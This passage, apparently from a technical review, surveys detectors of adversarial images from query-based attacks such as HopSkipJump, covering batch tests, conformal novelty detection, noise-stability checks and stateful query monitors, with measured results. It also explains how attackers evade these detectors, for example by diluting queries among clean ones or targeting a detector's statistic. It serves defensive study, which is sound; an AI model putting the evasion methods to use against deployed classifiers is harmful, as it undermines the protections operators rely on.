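An idealised calculation also suggests that VD could respond to ties. Suppose the features of each class cluster tightly around a centre, the centres are equally far apart, and the features of a tied image lie halfway between two of them. The features of a batch of tied images from random pairs of classes would have 44% of the variance of a clean batch with ten classes, and 50% with 1,000 classes. These percentages do not depend on the number of pixels. Real features are less orderly, and nobody seems to have measured their spread for HopSkipJump images.

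An attacker with full access to the network can weaken a test by targeting its statistic, but the attack may then fool the classifier less often. When Zhou and colleagues designed PGD to evade each statistic at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the power with batches of ten fell from 1.000 to 0.186 for VD and 0.818 for USAD. With batches of 50, USAD's power returned to 1.000. Gao and colleagues found that adding SAMMD's statistic to the attack's objective cut the share of images that fooled the classifier from 100% to 61%, and the test still detected the adversarial images.

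### Dilution

All the results so far are for batches that contain only adversarial images. An online service is more likely to receive a few among many clean ones, and the clean images weaken the signal.

Let η be the adversarial share of the batch. For PCD, the distance between the average kernel representations of the two groups is η times what it would be for a fully adversarial batch. The gap in spread that VD measures also shrinks roughly in proportion to η. If Δ stands for the size of the difference between clean and adversarial images, Zhou and colleagues show that the test detects the batch reliably when

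$$N_{\text{eff}}\;\eta^2\,\Delta^2 \;\gtrsim\; \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

where β is the acceptable probability of missing the batch and the symbol ≳ leaves out a constant factor. Because η is squared, halving the adversarial share requires four times the effective sample size, N_eff.

A larger batch alone cannot always raise N_eff enough. With 100 reference images and a batch of 50, N_eff is 33. A batch of 1,000 raises it only to 91, and it stays below 100 however large the batch is. Quadrupling it from 33 to 133 would take about 267 images in each group, so the operator has to enlarge the reference set too.

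Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 using a reference set of 100 images and PGD images with a perturbation size of 8/255. That is about twice HopSkipJump's median perturbation on ImageNet after 5,000 queries. The table gives USAD's power.

| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
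| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

When one image in a batch of 50 is adversarial, the test's power is 0.050, equal to its false-alarm rate, so it flags the batch no more often than a clean one. When 20 images in a batch of 1,000 are adversarial, also a 2% share, the test still fails to flag the batch about 89% of the time.

USAD's combination of statistics detected diluted batches less well than VD alone. At a change of 4/255, with 10 adversarial images among 50, USAD's power was 0.350 and VD's was 0.778. PCD's power in these batches was only 0.066, so it added mostly noise to the combined score. In a separate experiment on undiluted batches at 1/255, adding the MMD as a third statistic lowered USAD's power from 0.769 to 0.611.

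Dilution doesn't affect a detector that judges each image separately, but the detector's false alarms can outnumber the attacks. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, with 10 adversarial images among 1,000 queries, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 50 false alarms. Wan and Yang achieved a rate of 0.027%, which would produce fewer than one.

Mixing a single finished attack image into a batch of ordinary images hides it from a statistical test much better than the high dimension of image data does. The thousands of queries that produced the image are harder to hide because they may fill whole batches from the same account.

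### Harmless shifts

A batch test detects any difference that its statistic measures, whether or not an attacker caused it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, PCD flagged 7.8% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%. The 5% guarantee applies only to batches from the original distribution, and the new photographs come from a slightly different one.

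An operator can allow for such shifts by setting the threshold on harmless new images instead of shuffled ones. When Zhou and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD detected 99.6% of the PGD batches and VD detected 99.9%. Every image in those PGD batches was adversarial, with changes of 4/255. A weaker attack, or one mixed with clean images, would be harder to distinguish from a harmless shift. Customers' photographs also probably differ more from an operator's reference set than CIFAR-10.1 does from CIFAR-10.

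### Conformal novelty detection

A batch test does not identify which images to reject. Conformal novelty detection flags individual items in a group and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are ordinary. If 900 of 1,000 items are ordinary and a detector flags 100, ten of them wrongly, 10% of the flagged items are ordinary, but the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary items that are flagged, is only 1.1%.

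AdaDetect, a method from Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, can work with almost any classifier that outputs probabilities. It has four steps:

1. It splits the known ordinary items into a training set and a calibration set. A classifier learns to separate the training set from a mixture of the calibration set and the incoming items, which gives a novelty score.
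2. The method scores every calibration item and every incoming item.
3. Each incoming item gets a p-value, which is 1 plus the number of calibration items with a higher score, divided by 1 plus the size of the calibration set. If four of 1,000 calibration items score higher, p is 5/1,001, or about 0.005.
4. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the cut-off. For m incoming items and a target rate α, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most αi/m, and flags the i items with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 items and a target of 0.10, it can flag 100 items if the hundredth smallest p-value is at most 0.01.

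The guarantee's only assumption about the data is that the ordinary incoming items are exchangeable with the calibration items, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. It holds even for small samples.

An attacker who alters ordinary items breaks this assumption. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection* (Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues, 2025) does this with HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. The attacker asks AdaDetect once for its verdicts on all the incoming items and trains a separate model to imitate them. The attacker then runs the label-only attack against this model, changing items that AdaDetect had accepted until the model labels them as novel. This avoids sending AdaDetect thousands of queries for each item.

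The experiments tested the attack on four tabular datasets, including one of credit-card transactions, with 900 ordinary and 100 novel items. The attacker changed 200 items, and the target false discovery rate was 0.10. The table gives the measured false discovery rates.

| Attack | Credit card | Shuttle | KDD | Mammography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
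| Boundary Attack | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Most of these rates are close to the worst possible. If AdaDetect flags all 100 novel items and 200 altered ordinary ones, two thirds of its discoveries are false. Attackers who also had the training data and the true labels did only slightly better using HopSkipJump, with rates of 0.48 to 0.65, and about the same using the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack also worked when the attacker's model was a different type from the operator's, with rates of 0.50 to 0.67.

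Zhang and colleagues also prove how much of the guarantee survives. If an attacker who knows which items are ordinary alters m_a of them, and R is the total number of items that AdaDetect flags, then

$$\text{false discovery rate} \le \alpha + m_a\, E\left[\frac{1}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

The ordinary items that the attacker did not alter are still exchangeable with the calibration items, so they contribute at most α. Each altered item can add as much as 1/R, where R is the number of flagged items, because the attacker chose its score and the calibration set no longer represents such items. With α = 0.10, 200 altered items and 300 flagged items, the limit is 0.10 + 200/300 ≈ 0.77.

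The attack caused false alarms, but AdaDetect also caught more of the real novelties after it, 87% instead of 78% on the credit-card data with HopSkipJump. This was partly because some of the items that the attacker altered to trigger alarms were novelties that AdaDetect had previously missed. An attacker could use such false alarms to make an operator distrust the detector or switch it off.

The experiment does not show whether AdaDetect would flag an adversarial image. Even if the guarantee on its false discovery rate held, it would not ensure detection, because a detector that flags nothing has a false discovery rate of zero.

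## Detectors that test the surroundings of an image

HopSkipJump can estimate a direction only from a point where small random changes produce a mixture of labels, and its finished image lies at such a point. A clean image should nearly always keep its label under the same changes. A detector can look for this difference by running the classifier on several noisy copies of an image and counting how often the label flips. This test applies to each image separately, whereas USAD's noise statistic compares batches. The flip count does not depend on how much probability the other classes get, unlike entropy when the top two classes tie.

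### How often noise flips a label

Suppose an image lies at a distance m past a flat boundary, and the detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel value. Only the noise component along the boundary's normal can take the image back across. That component also has a standard deviation of σ, however many values the image has. The label therefore flips with probability

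$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The last column of the table is for a detector that makes 20 noisy copies and flags the image if at least four of them flip.

| Distance from the boundary | One copy flips | At least 4 of 20 flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| σ | 15.9% | 39% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | about 1 in 60 million |

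The formula also applies to clean images, which lie on the other side of the boundary. This detector would catch almost every tied image, but it would also flag 39% of clean images at a distance of σ from the boundary. The noise must therefore be small compared with the distance from a typical clean image to the boundary. HopSkipJump's median distances after 20,000 queries were 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, so for half the images the boundary is at most that far away. With σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, the label of an image at either distance would practically never flip. With σ = 0.1, the label of a CIFAR-10 image at 0.13 would flip in about 10% of copies.

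This test still works after the finished image is saved as an ordinary file. An image that lies 0.0026 inside the wrong class, far enough to survive rounding, still changes label in 40% of noisy copies at σ = 0.01. This holds even if the classifier's confidence rises so steeply past the boundary that a margin detector misses the image.

If the operator fixes the total ℓ2 length of the noise instead of σ, the noise reaches only a seventh as far towards the boundary on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet images have more pixels.

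The test misses an image that lies 3σ inside the wrong class, which is a distance of only 0.03 at σ = 0.01.

### What curvature changes

The curvature of real boundaries seems to make adversarial images less stable than the formula predicts. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measured this stability in *Persistent Classification*, using a quantity they call persistence. An image's 0.7-persistence is the largest σ up to which at least 70% of its noisy copies keep its label. Near a flat boundary, it is 1.9 times the image's distance from the boundary, so it is zero for an image exactly on the boundary.

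On photographs of goldfinches, the average persistence for VGG16, an ImageNet network, was 0.0146 for clean images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. The averages for the older AlexNet were 0.0155 and 0.0049. All the attacks used gradients. Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along the straight line from one photograph to its adversarial version, and it dropped sharply where the label changed. Persistence would have been about the same on both sides of a flat boundary, so they concluded that the boundary curves in favour of the original class.

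The pattern does not hold for the simplest classifiers of handwritten digits, for which adversarial images were more persistent than clean ones. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the large changes needed to fool those networks.

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao, 2017) found similar evidence of curvature. Cao used the Carlini–Wagner attack to make a network misread a handwritten 0 as each of the other digits, then sampled 10,000 random points from a small cube around each adversarial image. The network still labelled most of these points 0. If the boundary were flat, at least half of the points around a misclassified image would share its wrong label.

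In a high-dimensional space, a very slight curve can have this effect. Suppose the misclassified region is a ball of radius R and the finished image lies on its surface. Noise moves the image almost entirely sideways, by about σ√d, and the surface curves away beneath it. The probability of leaving the ball is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma d}{2R}\right)$$

With σ = 0.1 and R = 7,500, an ImageNet picture leaves the ball 84% of the time instead of 50%, while a CIFAR-10 image leaves it 51% of the time. The surface of such a ball would look almost flat, because the two most distant possible ImageNet pictures, all black and all white, are only 388 apart. A clean image just outside the ball is also less likely to flip than one near a flat boundary. With equal curvature, high dimension would therefore make a finished image easier to detect. However, real boundaries bend differently in different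 directions, and no experiment has measured this effect for HopSkipJump.

### Letting the neighbours vote

Cao's defence, region-based classification, uses the labels of neighbouring points to correct the classifier. It samples random points from a cube around the incoming image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. The operator chooses the largest cube that does not reduce accuracy on a set of clean images.

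Targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks always succeeded against the ordinary networks. Against networks that used the vote, they succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. An adapted attack that moved the images further past the boundary succeeded 64% of the time on MNIST when it doubled the size of the change.

Those attacks used the gradients of the underlying network. HopSkipJump can attack the vote itself because it needs only the label that the vote returns. In its original 2019 tests on MNIST, HopSkipJump used 2,000 queries to fool the vote on 93% of images with changes of at most 3 in ℓ2 distance, and on 82% with changes of at most 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a gradient attack tailored to this defence. It converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary networks.

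The ℓ2 limit of 3 was loose, since HopSkipJump's median distance on an undefended MNIST network was already 2.46 after 1,000 queries. The vote may have moved the adversarial images further from the originals while leaving them within the limit.

These tests used the vote as a classifier, not as a detector. If HopSkipJump finishes on the boundary of the vote, the leading labels are nearly tied. The attacker sees only the winning label, but the operator sees the vote count and could flag a close result.

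### Too fragile or too stable

A noise test cannot catch an image deep inside the wrong class. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to catch such images with a detector that uses two criteria. It relies on the fact that random noise rarely changes a clean image's label, yet a gradient attack can change it in a few steps.

For the first criterion, the detector adds Gaussian noise to the image and sums the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. A large total suggests the image is too close to a boundary. For the second, it runs PGD on the image twice, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class, and counts the steps in each run until the label changes. A large count suggests the image is too far from a boundary. The detector flags the image if the total or either count exceeds its threshold.

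A finished HopSkipJump image should fail the first criterion. Yu and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.1 on ImageNet. Suppose again that the original class starts with a probability of 0.99 and that its lead in raw scores shrinks evenly to zero over a distance of 0.84. Typical noise would then change the probabilities by a total of about 0.27 for the finished image, where the two classes are tied, and about 0.014 for the clean image.

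The detector did well against gradient attacks that were not designed to evade it. With changes of up to 0.03 per value on ImageNet, it caught 98% of PGD and Carlini–Wagner images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With changes of up to 0.1, or 25 steps in pixel value, it caught 90% of PGD images and 57% of Carlini–Wagner images.

Yu and colleagues then designed an attack to fool the classifier and satisfy both criteria. The table gives detection rates for its PGD version on ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 20% in every column.

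| Attack's step size | Noise criterion alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

With larger steps, the attack produced images that withstood noise, but PGD then took longer to change their labels. At worst, the full detector caught 49% of attack images at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and 26% at 10%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 37% and 19% at the same rates.

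Yu and colleagues expected the detector to work better on large images, because theory suggests that clean images lie closer to a boundary in higher dimensions. The comparison with CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for this, since the CIFAR-10 network had a different design and tolerated only a tenth as much noise.

They also ran the Boundary Attack against the classifier and detector together. This is one of the few tests of a label-only attack on a detector. The noise criterion alone did not stop the attack, but adding the second criterion made the attack much harder. An image counted as detected if its typical change stayed above 25 steps per value, so some detections may only reflect the Boundary Attack's slow progress.

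Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later circumvented the detector, along with the other twelve defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested the detector again with attacks that were not designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.91 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.96 for Square Attack, but only 0.59 for PGD and 0.54 for AutoAttack. On ImageNet, it was 0.81 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.86 for PGD. The detector may still be useful against an adversarial image at the decision boundary if the attacker has not planned for it.

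### Attacking the finished image again

Some detectors do the opposite and flag images whose labels a second attack can change unusually easily. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes several. One counts the steps the second attack needs, and another measures how far it has to move the image. These detectors suit attacks that stop at the boundary, unlike Yu and colleagues' step count, which suits attacks that go well past it.

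Morimoto and colleagues used a second attack to recover the correct label of attacked images, including those made with HopSkipJump. They took 1,000 successful HopSkipJump images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and applied a gradient attack to each image until its label changed. With each of three gradient attacks, the new label was the original one for 99.1% to 100% of the images. For LocalSearch, an attack that uses class probabilities, the figure was 91% to 99%.

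Morimoto and colleagues attribute the HopSkipJump result to the attack's binary search, which leaves its images close to the boundary with the original class. They did not test detection, because every image in the experiment was already known to be adversarial. But the result is direct evidence that the original class is nearly always the easiest to reach from a finished HopSkipJump image, large or small.

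### When stability adds to confidence

A stability test requires extra runs of the classifier, so it should provide information that the class probabilities do not. Kalita and Singh (2026) studied this question in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They made six mild edits to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, slight changes in brightness and contrast, noise with σ = 0.01, a blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of edits that leave the label unchanged with the size of the changes in confidence.

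They proved a simple limit on when a label can flip. Let γ be the leading class's lead in raw scores and Δ the list of changes that an edit makes to all the raw scores. A flip requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

To close the lead, the top score has to fall by at least γ relative to another score. The smallest Δ that does this lowers the top score by γ/2 and raises the other by γ/2, so its length is γ/√2. A lead of 3 therefore cannot disappear unless Δ has a length of at least 2.12.

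On clean images, the edits moved the scores of correctly and incorrectly classified images by similar amounts. The predicted label changed mainly for images whose top class had a small lead, and that lead was already visible in the classifier's original scores. In tests of frozen convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, the consistency score detected mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the maximum probability.

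PGD reversed this result because it makes the classifier confident in the wrong answer. The table gives AUROCs for separating clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Consistency, all six edits | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of the last hidden layer | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

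Noise alone did much worse than the six edits together. PGD images lie well past the boundary, so weak noise seldom brings them back across it, but a blur or JPEG compression can remove part of the pattern that the attack added.

A finished HopSkipJump image, by contrast, has a lead of almost zero, so even a tiny Δ can flip its label. The top-two margin reveals this without any extra runs. A noise test would add the most information for an image just past a steep boundary, where the classifier looks confident but the label is easily flipped. Kalita and Singh did not test label-only attacks.

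One version of PGD also tried to keep the wrong label stable under the edits. At 4/255, its strongest setting cut the consistency score's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.09, but the attack then fooled the classifier on only 6% of images instead of 98%. A milder setting fooled it on 70% and left an AUROC of 0.67, so an attacker could accept a lower success rate to be harder to detect.

### Inconsistency between layers

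The strong result for the last hidden layer suggests that a network's internal values contain evidence of an attack that its final label does not. Yun and colleagues built a detector on the hypothesis that an adversarial change grows abruptly at a few layers instead of steadily through the network. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 88% of attacked images had at least one jump above the normal range, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered images.

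The detector cannot measure these jumps directly because it does not have the clean original, so it relies on two substitutes. First, it uses small auxiliary networks, trained only on clean images, to reconstruct the values of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The score combines the average reconstruction error with a measure of how concentrated the errors are in a few layers.

Second, the detector applies a few learned transformations to the image and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the hidden layers. It gives more weight to images with high entropy, which should help with ties. The detector uses clean images to put both scores on a common scale, then squares and adds them.

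On ImageNet, the combined AUROC was above 0.99 for PGD, 0.98 for the one-step attack and 0.91 for Carlini–Wagner. Carlini–Wagner, the most similar of the three to HopSkipJump, was the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, SimBA fooled the undefended classifier on 94% of images with 1,000 queries. With the detector set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 2.4% of images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. SimBA uses the classifier's scores, and in this test it was not adapted to evade the detector.

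An adaptive version of PGD did much better. With changes of up to 8/255, it fooled the classifier and passed the detector on 77% to 79% of images at the same false-alarm rate. When the classifier's training had included adversarial images, that share fell to between 6% and 7%.

### Extra runs and false alarms

Making 20 noisy copies means running the classifier 21 times per image. In Kalita and Singh's measurements, six edits made classification 8 to 15 times slower. Yu and colleagues' detector took about five seconds per clean ImageNet image. The noise criterion took 0.07 seconds of that, and the search for any other class took nearly all the rest. The layer-based detector does not run an attack on each image, but its auxiliary parts have about 1.5 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protects.

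An operator could save work by running the noise test only on images with a small lead. This would still cover finished HopSkipJump images but would let confident PGD images through. Kalita and Singh also offer a rule for choosing the cut-off, which uses unlabelled clean images to find a lead above which a flip is unlikely. With the allowed risk set at 5%, at most 0.3% of the images in any run flipped after the rule had cleared them. But the rule cleared only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks, so most images would still need the noise test.

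Noise and compression also change the labels of some clean images. In the same study, adding noise once with σ = 0.01 changed the label of 6.1% of CIFAR-10 images, 1.8% of the larger photographs in the STL-10 dataset, and 21.9% of retinal scans. JPEG compression changed 21.7% of the CIFAR-10 labels. These networks had learned their features from ImageNet and only their last layer was new, so networks trained fully on the images might be more stable.

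The operator can set the threshold on clean images, but that threshold may not work on new ones. Yun and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured 5.6% on fresh images from the same dataset. The rate rose when the images came from a different source. Setting the threshold again on clean images from that source brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

Testing more noisy copies gives a more precise flip rate, but it cannot distinguish a clean image on a flat boundary from a finished attack image on the same boundary, because half the copies change label in both cases.

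## Detectors that watch the sequence of queries

HopSkipJump produces a single, slightly changed image, but it sends the classifier thousands of queries to find it. Most of these queries are near-copies of one another, sent in batches around one boundary point after another.

The copies are nearly identical. With the default settings and an ImageNet picture at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original, two copies would differ in only about seven of their 150,528 values after rounding to whole numbers. Ordinary photographs are hardly ever that close. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reported that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet images.

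A query-sequence detector looks for such similarity during the attack. Papers call these detectors "stateful" because they keep a record of past queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design. The detector converts each incoming image into a short fingerprint and compares it with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries. If its similarity to any of them passes a threshold, the operator can reject the query or ban the account.

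### Counting near neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind for adversarial images. (This Chen is not the HopSkipJump author.) The fingerprint is a list of 256 numbers that a small neural network, called an encoder, computes from the image. The detector compares fingerprints instead of raw pixels because a slight rotation or shift changes many pixel values, and because keeping customers' pictures takes space and raises privacy concerns.

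The encoder learns from pairs of images. One pair consists of an image and an altered version of it, with encodings e_i and e_p. The other consists of two different images, with encodings e_j and e_n. Training minimises

$$\|e_i - e_p\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|^2\right)$$

The first term pulls the two versions of the same picture together. The second pushes different pictures apart until their distance reaches m.

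For each new query, the detector averages the distances to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account. It raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner set so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger one. The operator then bans the account and the detector clears its record, so the attacker loses one account per alarm.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a targeted Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, or one every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can evaluate a new one, so it was raising alarms at almost the fastest rate possible.

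Li, Shan and colleagues later ran the same detector against HopSkipJump. It raised an alarm after 52 queries on average but flagged only 1.7% of queries, because it clears its record after each alarm. An alarm that early is enough if a ban ends the attack, but when the attacker could continue and lost only the flagged queries, every attack succeeded.

### Blacklight's hashed fingerprints

Blacklight, the detector that Li, Shan and colleagues built, flags nearly every query in a HopSkipJump attack. It computes each fingerprint in four steps:

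1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, which removes most small changes.
2. It puts all the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for an ImageNet image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 of these overlapping windows.
3. It converts each window into a hash, a number that is the same for identical windows and unrelated for windows that differ at all. The calculation includes a secret value, so outsiders cannot predict the hashes.
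4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any single earlier query, whichever account sent it. Suppose an image has N hashes, and D of them differ from those of another image. The probability of a match is then at most

$$\sum_{k=26}^{50} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}}$$

This is the chance that more than 25 of 50 randomly drawn hashes are among the N − D that the images share. Hashes look random, so keeping the 50 highest is like drawing 50 at random. If two images share only a quarter of their hashes, the chance is below one in 20,000. Near-copies share almost all their hashes, since changing one rounded value in a CIFAR-10 image alters at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes.

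Li, Shan and colleagues ran targeted HopSkipJump attacks on 50 ImageNet images and 100 CIFAR-10 images. Blacklight detected every attack, after an average of seven queries on ImageNet and six on CIFAR-10. It flagged 98.3% of the ImageNet queries and 96.4% of the CIFAR-10 queries. When the operator rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-alarm rate on the ordinary test images was below 0.1%.

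After seven queries, HopSkipJump has not yet begun to estimate a direction, so the alarm probably comes from the first binary search. Suppose the starting picture and the original differ by 70 steps per value on average. The search halves its interval each time, so the seventh blend differs from the sixth by 1/128 of that difference, or about half a step. About 1% of the values then round differently, which leaves about 58% of the 50-value windows unchanged, just over the half that Blacklight requires. One query earlier, only about a third of the windows would match.

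### The pattern of changes between queries

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced GWAD, a detector that does not compare the images themselves. It looks at the direction of the change from each query to the next. For three successive queries, Park and colleagues define the delta similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

$$DS = \cos\angle\left(x_{i-1}-x_{i-2},\; x_i-x_{i-1}\right)$$

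For HopSkipJump's copies of a boundary point, the cosine of the angle between successive changes is almost always close to −0.5. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* explains why. If three successive copies use the random offsets u₁, u₂ and u₃, the changes between them are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. The offsets are nearly perpendicular, so if each has a length of 1, the dot product of the two changes is about −1. By Pythagoras, each change has a length of about √2. The cosine is therefore about −1/(√2 × √2) = −0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees.

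The values cluster more tightly around −0.5 as images get larger, with a typical deviation of about 0.6/√d, or 0.011 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0016 for ImageNet. High dimension makes HopSkipJump's estimates less accurate, and it also makes the queries used for them easier to recognise. Clean CIFAR-10 images in random order have nearly the same average, −0.49, but their individual values vary widely. During a binary search the queries lie on one line, so the value is 1 or −1.

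GWAD collects the latest 256 values in a histogram, and a small neural network classifies it as ordinary use or as one of six attacks. It detected HopSkipJump in 100% of the samples on ImageNet and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. It also detected QEBA and SurFree every time on CIFAR-10, although it had not been trained on either. With histograms of 16 queries, GWAD detected HopSkipJump every time but identified the type of attack correctly only 92% of the time.

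Those sequences contained only attack queries. When ten ordinary images arrived for every attack query, GWAD detected none of the HopSkipJump samples on ImageNet, much as clean images hide an attack from a batch test. Park and colleagues then added a filter that compares the outlines in each image with those in recent ones and passes only similar images to GWAD, which raised the detection rate to 99.83%.

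### Checking the class probabilities too

Like an attack, a fixed camera produces many similar images, so a detector that checks only for similarity can raise a false alarm. The two-phase detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 therefore adds a second check.

Its first phase resembles Blacklight but requires less similarity between queries to treat one as suspicious. For ImageNet, it samples 75 windows from each image and treats the query as suspicious if more than seven match windows from earlier queries. It also adds randomness to the rounding and sorts suspicious queries into groups.

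Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second phase takes the class predicted for the first query and lists the probability the classifier gave that class for each query in the group. The Ljung–Box test then checks whether values in this list are correlated with those a few places earlier. An attack should produce such a correlation because it chooses new queries based on earlier replies. Lee and colleagues expect no such correlation from camera stills, although a gradual change such as dusk could presumably cause one.

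They compared the detector with Blacklight on sequences of 50 ImageNet queries, using 100 sequences of each kind. The table gives the number flagged.

| Sequence | Blacklight | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 queries of an attack | 100 | 100 |
| Different ImageNet images | 18 | 0 |
| One image with varying random noise | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 |

The third row suggests a possible weakness. Within one round, HopSkipJump also sends copies of one image with different random changes, and no copy depends on the reply to another. The first 50 queries of an attack do show a trend, because they include a binary search. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the second phase would flag a group of queries that came entirely from the middle of a round.

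In a longer stream that mixed attacks with ordinary images and camera stills, the detector had a detection rate of 1.00 for HopSkipJump on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with false-alarm rates of 0.04 on ImageNet and 0.00 on CIFAR-10. However, the paper defines the false-alarm rate in two ways. The ImageNet figure could mean that 4% of ordinary queries caused an alarm, which would be far too many for a busy service, or that 4% of flagged queries were ordinary, which would be much easier to accept.

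### How early the alarm comes

The table compares the number of queries an attack makes before it is detected with the number it needs when there is no detector. The figures for the two-phase detector are an average over five attacks and a range for HopSkipJump. The other figures are for HopSkipJump alone, with an average before detection and a median for the full attack.

| Detector and images | Queries before detection | Queries for an undefended attack |
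|---|---|---|
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 52 | 957 |
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 957 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 7 | 12,625 |
| Two-phase detector, ImageNet | about 45 | 20,000–24,000 |

On ImageNet, both detectors flag an attack before it has used 0.3% of the queries it needs. After 45 queries, HopSkipJump has found its first boundary point and submitted about 20 of its first hundred copies, but has not yet taken a step. GWAD needs 258 queries to fill its usual histogram, and by then the attack is in its second round.

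Lee and colleagues argue that detectors triggered by near-ties between the top two classes respond too late, because an attacker whose queries reach the decision boundary is already close to success. This objection is weaker for HopSkipJump, which reaches the boundary within its first few dozen queries. At that point the image is still heavily distorted, and a targeted attack needs thousands more queries.

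Newer attacks give detectors fewer queries to examine. DPAttack averages 19 queries on Google's Cloud Vision, fewer than the 50 that Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector has to collect. To simulate more efficient attacks, Li, Shan and colleagues gave Blacklight only a small, evenly spaced sample of the queries from each CIFAR-10 attack. With 50 queries, Blacklight detected every HopSkipJump attack and 89% of Boundary Attacks. With ten, it detected 91% of HopSkipJump attacks and 48% of Boundary Attacks. These results are only a rough guide, because a real ten-query attack might space its queries differently.

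### Honest users who send similar images

Park and colleagues measured how often GWAD, Blacklight and PIHA raised false alarms on several kinds of harmless images. PIHA uses perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that stay similar when an image changes slightly.

| Harmless queries | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
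| Infrared images from the air | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

False-alarm rates from shuffled research datasets are therefore a poor guide to the rates on a service that receives video. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes many false alarms to comparing queries one pair at a time, since two harmless images can happen to be very similar. Even GWAD would wrongly flag nearly one in five of the film frames.

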